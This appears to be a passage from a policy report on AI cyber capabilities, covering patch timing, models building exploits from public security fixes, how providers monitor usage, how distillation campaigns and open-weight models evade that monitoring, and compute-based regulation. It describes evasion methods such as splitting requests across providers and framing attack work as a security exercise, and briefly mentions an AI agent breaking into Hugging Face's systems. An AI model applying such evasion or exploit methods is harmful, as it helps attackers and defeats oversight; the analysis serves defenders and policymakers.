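L is the time between defenders getting the model and attackers getting an equivalent. The other terms are the times needed to find a flaw (f), repair it (r) and get the repair installed (i). If T is negative, attackers get the equivalent before the repair is installed.

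L ranges from four to seven months, the lag that AISI measured. According to Anthropic, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average, and researchers by convention wait up to 90 days before disclosing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch appears so that users can install it. The table assumes one month to find each flaw, and its last row assumes an operator that needs six months to install updates. All figures in the table are in months.

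| Case | Find | Repair | Install | T if L = 4 | T if L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company repairing its own servers | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Typical patch, 45 days to install | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Repair takes the full 90 days | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Equipment that is hard to update | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | −3.5 | −0.5 |

The same staged release can therefore give a cloud company months more than it needs and a hospital with old machines too little time. Three more months of lag would make a large difference to a slow repair, but so would finishing the repair three months sooner, and defenders have more influence over how quickly they make repairs than over the lag.

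If GLM-5.3 counts as the equivalent, Glasswing's first members had 143 days, or 4.7 months. If it takes three months to find a typical flaw and install the fix, they had about seven weeks to spare. Members who joined on 2 June had 87 days, slightly less than the three months they needed. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, and nearly all of them had no early access.

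The best argument against keeping the first group small comes from Z.ai, which contends that open-source developers and small security teams should have strong defensive tools too. Hugging Face, for instance, said it used GLM-5.2 in July to defend itself against the OpenAI agent that broke into its systems. Widening the group helps more defenders but makes it more likely that someone will misuse the model or leak access. Anthropic tried to reduce that risk by requiring new members to meet its security standards first.

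The formula also assumes that work on each flaw starts as soon as it turns up. The 75 open-source patches came in the first 45 days, about 1.7 a day. At that pace, maintainers would have repaired 203 of the 530 reported flaws after four months, 355 after seven, and all of them after ten and a half. The real pace probably picked up, since many of the reports were new in May. But Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws waiting, and every delay in the queue shortens the head start just as a slow repair does.

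### When a fix helps the attacker

A published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new. Doing this used to take rare skills. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the model's slowest Windows attack took less than six hours. Organisations respond much more slowly, because they often test an update before installing it and may have to take systems offline.

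Those tests used a restricted model. In October 2026, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with GLM-5.3, which anyone could download. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. Mozilla publishes fixes in its source code before it ships them to users and, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), describes them as ordinary improvements. The model worked out which changes concerned security and built attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, a user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read a file on their computer.

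Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took 12 to 48 hours. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work, and the model never refused. The researchers had presented the task as a security exercise, which a real attacker could do just as easily.

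The six successes out of six may not carry over to future attacks or other browsers. The attacks on the newest versions all needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159 on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it, so future attacks should be harder. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though Ament and colleagues don't rule out that better prompts or a stronger open model would succeed. They also make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

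Even so, the result changes the calculation for every flaw that Glasswing's members repair in public code. Once the fix is visible, finding and repairing are done, so f and r are zero and L is the time an attacker needs to build an attack from the fix. If that takes two days and the fix waits seven days for the next release, T is 2 − 7 = −5 days, even for users who update immediately. Firefox and Chrome release updates every week, more often than most software does.

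Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, a small staged release that puts users ahead of attackers. This approach would help most with open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Keeping code secret gives less protection than it used to, because Mythos Preview also built complete attacks from 8 of 21 Windows patches without seeing the source code. Epoch AI hasn't tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

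## What can usage monitoring see, and what does it miss?

Once a staged release ends and everyone can use the model, the developer relies mainly on usage monitoring, watching what customers ask for and cutting off those who misuse the model. Monitoring covers only requests that reach the developer's servers or those of a cooperating host. A rival laboratory can get around it by distilling a closed model under false names. An attacker can avoid it altogether by running an open-weight model on private machines.

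### How providers watch their customers

A provider first checks who is opening an account. Classifiers, models trained to recognise a type of content, then score the text of each request. Other software looks for odd patterns across accounts. Staff investigate what these systems flag, ban accounts that break the rules and sometimes share or publish what they find.

CNAS describes four kinds of clue. The prompt shows what the customer wants. The email address and payment card suggest who the customer is, and the network address suggests where the request came from. The account's behaviour over time shows how much the customer asks, when, and how closely the account resembles others.

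A developer often can't tell from a single request whether someone is using its model to collect training data. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of honest customers might send that prompt, but if tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, somebody is probably building a training set.

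OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages with fewer signs that the writer was not a native speaker. A friendly message in good English looks the same whoever sends it, so investigators have to look at what else the account is doing. This other activity can reveal a lot. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a group that ran invented personas on social media and also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and for help polishing internal work reports, which revealed some of the group's security precautions.

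Usage monitoring requires that traffic pass through the provider's servers, that accounts correspond to real people or companies, and that there be few enough providers to share what they find. If there are too many to do that, a customer banned by one company can move to another.

### The alleged copying campaigns

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory that wants to distil the model has to hide who it is. Anthropic has accused four companies of doing so, three in February 2026 and Alibaba in June:

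| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning, long tasks |

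For the February cases, Anthropic relied partly on metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. It says the metadata led to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's requests fitted the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, but outsiders can't check them because it described the evidence without publishing the underlying records.

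Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Monitoring gave Anthropic an unusually good view of how a competitor worked, but MiniMax still got 13 million exchanges with Claude.

In a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to The Standard. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If Anthropic is right, the defences it announced in February did not prevent a larger campaign two months later, though better detection could explain part of the higher count.

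*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, puts the total at 44.8 million exchanges or more. The four company figures add up to 45.35 million. SCSP's total equals Anthropic's rounded February total of 16 million plus the 28.8 million for Alibaba, which probably explains the difference. Both totals are lower bounds based on one company's counts, so the difference hardly matters.

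Such campaigns are hard to spot partly because they spread their traffic across many accounts. Dividing 28.8 million exchanges by 25,000 accounts and 45 days gives about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily send. The average for active accounts must be higher if Anthropic was banning accounts and the operators were replacing them. But even if each account survived for only a third of the period, it would have sent 77 exchanges a day, which is still unremarkable, so only the similarity between accounts reveals the campaign.

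Other American companies have made similar complaints. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* reports that a single campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, though Google did not say who was responsible. It also reports that OpenAI told Congress DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models. Just Security traces the suspicion back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface.

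The American government then made its own accusations. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Quartz, 2026). In the September advisory, the three agencies alleged that Moonshot had drawn on 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies described the campaigns as "likely" known to the Chinese government but did not allege that it directed them.

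China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless, accused Washington of seeking an AI monopoly and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press (2026). None of the six companies named in the advisory answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

### Small projects leave little trace

Some of the copying is public because Chinese researchers describe it in their own papers. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its story, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), reports that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use in China.

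In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and trained a Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is that a laboratory can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

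A provider that looks for enormous volume will miss a project that needs only 5,000 answers, which four or five of the accounts in the alleged Alibaba campaign would have collected on average. The cheap reasoning models of 2025 needed even less data. One of them, s1, learned from 1,000 examples. Monitoring can make it hard to copy a wide range of skills, which takes a lot of data, but it is unlikely to stop someone who wants one narrow skill. This is a serious weakness for fixed-capability targets, where the whole danger may come from one narrow skill.

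### Who sees which clues

Requests to a closed model often pass through other companies first. CNAS traces these routes and finds that the clues end up in different hands:

| Route to the model | What the company on that route can see | What the model's developer can see | Incentive to report copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own interface | All four kinds of clue | All four | Strong, because copying erodes its lead |
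| Cloud platform such as Amazon's | All four | Little or nothing | Weaker, because it sells many developers' models |
| Routing service that passes requests to several providers | Who its customer is | Prompts, but under the routing service's identity | Weak, because it earns money from traffic |
| Unauthorised reseller | Often the prompts and the customer's identity | Prompts, but with a false identity and origin | None, because it sells concealment |

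The third and fourth rows cover requests sent to the developer's own interface. If a request goes to a cloud platform instead, the developer may not see the prompt. Amazon, for instance, promises customers that it won't share their prompts or the model's answers with the companies whose models it hosts. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want that promise, but it also hides a distiller's requests from the developer.

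Resellers, known in the Chinese market as transfer stations, mix requests meant to copy a model with ordinary coding and translation requests. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. SCSP cautions that using a reseller doesn't prove that a customer is distilling anything, since many customers are people in China who just want to use Claude.

Spreading a campaign across providers hides its size. Suppose that each provider notices a pattern only after a million similar requests. A campaign of three million would be obvious at one provider. Split evenly among four, it would put 750,000 requests on each, and nobody would notice without adding the numbers together. In general, if a campaign needs V requests and each of n providers has a detection threshold of τ, the campaign stays hidden when:

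V / n < τ

The largest campaign that can stay hidden is therefore about n × τ, which grows in proportion to the number of providers. According to the NSA's summary of the advisory, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, Chinese companies distribute their requests to avoid detection at any single point.

Providers can counter this by sharing information. Covering every pair of companies would take three agreements for three companies and 45 for ten, so a central body makes more sense. The Frontier Model Forum already lets its members exchange some information. CNAS wants it to admit routing services and xAI, which was not a member in June, and to set up a shared database of hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts. Two companies could then discover that they had received matching prompts without showing each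 other the text. An ordinary hash changes completely when one word changes, so the database would need hashes designed to be similar for similar texts.

Companies also hesitate to share customer information with competitors because they worry that doing so could breach antitrust rules or the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about their customers' messages and records. American regulators issued guidance in 2014 that addressed the antitrust concern for conventional cyberattacks, and CNAS recommends similar guidance for distillation. That could help a handful of American companies share information, but a foreign reseller has no reason to take part.

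### What the defences cost

Stricter identity checks are the most obvious response. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited those routes most. Honest students and small companies now face more paperwork, and a reseller with bought credentials may still pass.

Hiding a model's full reasoning also makes copying harder, but it stops paying customers from checking how the model reached its answer. Copiers look for ways around it, and Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot both tried to obtain such reasoning from Claude.

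The agencies suggested a more aggressive defence in September. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists three immediate steps for American developers: detect suspicious activity, share intelligence, and subtly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects to altering answers because every false alarm gives an ordinary customer worse answers without their knowledge.

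How often that would happen depends on how rare distillers are. Let b be the share of accounts that belong to distillers, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of ordinary accounts it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged account really belongs to a distiller is:

P = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose that a provider has 10 million accounts, that 25,000 belong to distillers, and that its detector catches 90% of them:

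| False-alarm rate (f) | Distillers flagged | Ordinary accounts flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22,500 | 99,750 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 22,500 | 9,975 | 69% |
| 0.01% | 22,500 | about 1,000 | 96% |

If a provider alters its answers to suspected distillers, a detector that wrongly flags only one ordinary account in a hundred would degrade service for more than four innocent customers for every distiller. Those customers may never find out, whereas a banned customer does and can appeal. Checking groups of linked accounts should produce far fewer false alarms than judging each account alone, so altering answers is easier to justify against a large coordinated campaign than against a single suspicious user.

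Altered answers may not do much damage to a careful copier either. NovaSky discarded worked solutions whose final answer was wrong, and anyone training a model on mathematics or code can do the same. Tampering would be harder to notice in subjects where no program can check the answer, but it would also do more harm there to an innocent customer who relied on the answer.

### The government's response

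On 23 April 2026, Kratsios issued NSTM-4, a White House memorandum that described foreign distillation as a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign. The administration said it would share information with American AI companies and look for ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. According to Axios, Kratsios also argued that abilities gained this way might not last as detection improves. That can only be true of future models, because a model that has already learned from Claude keeps what it learned, as does every copy of it if the developer has published the weights.

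A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the State Department to assess distillation campaigns regularly and publish a list of the companies responsible. It would also authorise sanctions blocking those companies' assets, and officials would have to decide whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation.

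The bill has made little visible progress since. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the federal government to pass it, and it will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January. Hansen is concerned with safety as much as trade, and argues that slowing the copiers would give American developers more time to make their own models safe.

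Critics mostly object to how the bill defines the offence. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, describes concern that the definition relies too much on breaches of a company's terms of service. These private contracts differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could in effect rewrite the grounds for federal sanctions. The report suggests requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. It also suggests that Congress require a public summary of the evidence against each listed company, because the government might otherwise depend on accusations from that company's competitors. Both changes seem sensible given how little of Anthropic's evidence outsiders can inspect.

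A newer, milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 22 October). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers.

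That line is hard to draw because nearly everyone in the industry distils. Even the administration defends legitimate distillation, which Kratsios called "vital" to open innovation in July, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), published the same week he accused Moonshot. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month. According to Reuters' sources, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing concrete.

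### How much would stopping distillation achieve?

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disputed this, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that the success of Moonshot's Kimi owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources.

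The token counts are inconclusive. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and notes that even a third of this would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1. But the three companies didn't have equal shares of the exchanges. At the same average number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain only 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data. The agencies allege that DeepSeek also distilled GPT, Gemini and Grok models, so its real total could be much higher.

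Capability trends are ambiguous too. SCSP reads an Epoch AI chart as showing that the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew from about 3 points in January 2025 to about 9 in November 2025. The agencies say the campaigns had been running since late 2024. Distillation didn't close the gap in that period, but the gap might have grown more without it.

A rough calculation shows what a perfect defence might be worth. Suppose that distillation cuts the compute a copier needs by a factor of s, and that the cost of matching a given model falls by a factor of g each year for other reasons. A copier with a fixed budget that loses access to the teacher has to wait this many extra years:

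D = ln(s) / ln(g)

Epoch AI thinks distillation gives several-fold savings. If s is 3 and g is 4, the delay is about nine and a half months. If g is 15, which corresponds to the 10x yearly gain from algorithms in the earlier price table, the delay is about five months. High estimates of g may already include some gains from distillation, in which case the true delay would be longer. A developer that can triple its spending wouldn't have to wait. Real defences will also let some distillation through, so the likely benefit is a delay of months rather than lasting control. That delay would still give defenders more time to repair software.

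### Which models do attackers use?

How much open-weight models weaken monitoring depends on whether attackers choose them, and the available evidence on that is lopsided. OpenAI's threat reports describe people who used ChatGPT because those are the people OpenAI can see. If criminals switched to downloaded models, OpenAI would catch fewer of them, and its figures would look the same as if monitoring had scared them off.

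Evidence about the other models has to come from the attacks themselves, for example from malware that investigators take apart. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware that sent instructions to one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and ran the commands it got back. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian group APT28. A month earlier, the security company Cato Networks had examined two chatbots sold to criminals as WormGPT, one built on the open-weight Mixtral and the other on xAI's Grok.

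Capable attackers also use closed models, even though they risk detection. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, after presenting the work as defensive security testing. Anthropic noticed, banned the accounts and warned the victims. CNAS describes a group that Microsoft sued in December 2024 for reselling stolen access to OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud so that customers could make sexual deepfakes. Open image generators were already available, yet these customers paid for a monitored service.

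These cases show that attackers use both kinds of model, but they are too few to show which kind is more common or whether that is changing. Most also predate GLM-5.3, the first open model that came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks. Before then, attackers who wanted the best help had a strong reason to accept monitoring. That reason weakens as the capability lag shortens, and the open models were already cheaper in AISI's tests.

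What monitoring achieves depends on how many attackers switch and how well they do afterwards. Suppose that monitoring blocks a share k of attacks that would otherwise succeed, that a share m of the blocked attackers turn to an unmonitored model, and that they then succeed with probability r. The share of attacks prevented is:

H = k × (1 − m × r)

If k is 80% and m and r are both 50%, monitoring prevents 60% of attacks. If m and r both rise to 90%, it prevents only 15%, even though the provider's classifiers work as well as before and its threat reports look just as impressive. Nobody has good estimates of m or r, but r at least should rise as open models improve.

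Governments can also avoid monitoring by using a monitored model to build one that outsiders can't monitor. Reuters found more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the subject, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The American companies could have noticed while the researchers were collecting those outputs, but they receive no data from people using the finished systems. A Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked on a system powered by DeepSeek, according to CNAS.

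### What cloud hosts could still notice

Open-weight models sometimes run where a company can monitor their use. The largest models need expensive servers, so many people rent access. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer models from the Chinese companies accused of distillation. Customers of these cloud services send every prompt to the cloud company, which could in principle run the same classifiers as OpenAI or Anthropic. The malware that CERT-UA found, for example, sent its requests to a Qwen model hosted by Hugging Face.

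A customer can also rent bare machines and install the model on them. The host normally sees the account, the payments, the amount of computing and some of the network traffic, but not the prompts. It can infer little about what a customer is doing from a large bill for AI chips, since a drug company and a hacker may run the same model on the same hardware. These records are more useful after an attack, when investigators already have a network address or a date to look for.

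Hosts also have only a limited time to monitor the use of a new ability. Open models that fit on a home graphics card trail the frontier by up to a year, while the best open models of any size trail it by about four months. So for up to about eight months, an ability may be openly available but still require hardware that most people have to rent. Once a model with that ability fits on a home computer, people can run it without a host.

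So far, hosts don't seem to be using that time. None of them blocked Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox, for example. But a host that refused every request described as a security exercise would also turn away the security firms that test their clients' systems. To distinguish these firms from attackers, a host needs information about the customer, such as whether it has permission to test a particular system.

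Hosts have less reason than developers to collect that information. Cloud companies sell privacy, and CNAS notes that their promises may limit even their internal use of customers' data. The developer of a closed model can require monitoring in each host's licence. But anyone with enough chips can host an open model without asking its developer, so customers who dislike monitoring can switch hosts. If the big cloud companies agreed to monitor use, they could still catch careless attackers and those who need a lot of computing at short notice, but not an attacker who owns a few servers.

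## Do rules based on computing power reach cheap copies?

Laws in the EU, California and New York apply their strictest duties only to AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power. A copy usually takes much less computing power than the original, so it can match a regulated model and still fall outside the rules.

### Why regulators chose training compute

A government that wants to supervise dangerous models has to identify them, preferably before release. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but a developer can estimate its compute before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. The European Commission (2025), in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, tells developers to make this estimate before the main training run. They can use a simple formula:

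C ≈ 6 × P × D

The computing power used to train a model can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Compute is a rough guide to a model's ability because it reflects both the model's size and the amount of training data. The European Commission calls it an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present.

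Few organisations can afford large amounts of compute, so a high compute threshold spares universities and small companies the paperwork. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, at $5.6 million. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $17 million and 10²⁶ about $170 million.

Heim and Pilz argue that regulating the largest users of compute can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, if those risks come from the most capable models. But they note that a specialised model that predicts how viral proteins interact with a host could help someone develop a bioweapon, and it may need little compute. The European and Californian rules would not cover such a model even if it took a lot of compute, because both apply only to models with general abilities.

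### The thresholds today

The EU applies two computing thresholds under its AI Act. Above 10²³ operations, the European Commission normally treats a model that generates language, or images or video from text, as a general-purpose model. The provider's duties, listed in the Commission's *General FAQ*, include documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Releasing a model under a free and open-source licence can remove the documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

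The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

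Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for the result if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² for any other.

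Cheap fine-tuning uses far less computing power than these limits. NovaSky used about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations to copy o1-preview's skill in competition mathematics, assuming the chips ran at half their peak speed. That is less than a hundredth of even the lower fallback figure. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet its test and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

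California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law requires a developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue can therefore train a very large model without having to publish or follow such a plan.

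New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute, according to a client alert on JD Supra, a legal news site. It also covered any model distilled from one of these at a compute cost of more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law dropped the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test for models, and adopted California's revenue test. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

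The dropped clause would have covered fewer copies than its wording suggests. The first version applied only to developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, so it would not have covered a small group distilling its first model, though it could have covered a rich laboratory distilling a competitor's.

The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reports that it so far does not cover open-weight models. Government testers have still examined some of them. *Sovereign by necessity?* records that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July, and that American and British testers published their assessment on 23 July. The assessment gave defenders a few days' notice before the planned release, but the testers had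 no way under the voluntary framework to make Moonshot wait.

### A copy below every threshold

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in revenue trains a closed model, the teacher, with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A second company trains a student model with 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text. It then buys 500 billion tokens of the teacher's answers, keeps the best fifth and trains the student on it. Assume the teacher uses 500 billion parameters for each token and that generating a token takes two operations per parameter.

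| Step | Operations | Counts towards the student's EU total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student on ordinary text | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generating the answers, including rejected ones | 5 × 10²³ | Yes, unless the answers are public |
| Training the student on the answers it keeps | 2.4 × 10²² | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10²⁶ | No |

The student's total is about 4.1 × 10²⁴, two fifths of the EU's higher threshold and a twenty-fourth of the American one. Including the teacher's training would put the total above both, but the European Commission expressly excludes it. The exclusion is reasonable, because otherwise even a tiny, weak student of a large model would count as a systemic risk, but it leaves most of the compute behind the student's abilities out of the total.

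The second company could save more by starting from somebody else's open base model and doing only the last two steps. If the base model took 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, training on the answers adds less than 1%, or about 15% with the cost of generating them. Both are well below a third. The duties in each case would be:

| Model | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act, first version | RAISE Act, amended |
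|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | General duties plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Published risk plan and transparency reports | Covered, if its compute cost over $100 million | Covered, much as in California |
| Student trained from scratch | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary | None | Covered if it cost over $5 million and its developer met the spending test | None |
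| Open base model fine-tuned on the answers | Normally none for the fine-tuner | None | Covered on the same two conditions | None |

At DeepSeek's stated price, training the student from scratch costs about $6 million, slightly above the old New York limit. Better chips alone would bring the cost below $5 million in about six months. The EU's duties also apply only to those who put a model on the European market, so they don't cover a criminal who fine-tunes a downloaded model for private use.

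DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's short cyber tasks, comes close to this example. Epoch AI estimates that the model's training compute is 3% below the EU threshold, but the estimate is too rough to show whether the model is above or below it. The Commission accepts errors of up to 30% from developers who calculate their own totals.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission could use this power on a student model that matches the current frontier. However, it explains that the level counted as "most advanced" will change over time. In Toner's terms, the Act has a frontier target. A copy of last year's best model may therefore fall outside that target, even though the copy would help an attacker as much as the original did.

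### The threshold also catches too many models

A growing number of large models exceed a fixed threshold, even as copies fall below it. If chips keep improving 1.49x a year, the price of 10²⁵ operations will fall from $17 million to about $5 million in three years, and many developers' budgets are growing too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the 10²⁶ threshold that California and New York use. In that forecast, the number of models added grows each year.

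The current count is less certain. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* reports second-hand that more than 30 models were above 10²⁵ in May 2026. A month earlier, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass that threshold in the coming months. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* cites an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models, and possibly 126 more, above the EU's lower threshold of 10²³.

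France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi (2025). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It made a review one of its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but by April it had not committed to a change.

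A higher threshold would reduce the number of regulated models, but copies would slip under it sooner. If the original took C₀ operations, the threshold is T, and the compute needed to match a model falls by a factor of a each year, a copy drops below the threshold after this many years:

t = ln(C₀ / T) / ln(a)

For the teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the results are:

| Threshold | Compute needed falls 3x a year | Compute needed falls 10x a year |
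|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 10²⁶ | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |

Distillation shortens these times. If it cuts the compute needed to a third, copying the teacher takes 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below 10²⁶ from the first day.

Lowering the threshold enough to cover NovaSky's fine-tuning would leave regulators supervising students and amateurs all over the world. The threshold would have to be near 10²⁰, less than ten times the compute a hobbyist used to rebuild GPT-2 in two hours.

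A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would keep the number of newly covered models steady, at a forecast 14 to 16 a year. This suits a rule aimed at frontier models but makes it even weaker against copies. If frontier compute grows 5x a year, a developer could repeat today's largest run 17 months from now without being covered.

The AI Act has another way to remove models that are no longer near the frontier. A provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence and keep complying while the Commission decides. The Commission can also add benchmarks to its criteria, which could cover a capable student model however little compute its training took. But somebody has to find the model and test it, which can happen only after it has been trained.

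Training compute may also become a less reliable measure of a model's ability as models use more compute to answer. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* describes a hypothesis that halving training compute and doubling the compute used for each answer leaves performance unchanged. If that holds, a developer can stay below a training compute threshold and make up the lost performance by using more compute for each answer.

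### Does distillation defeat export controls?

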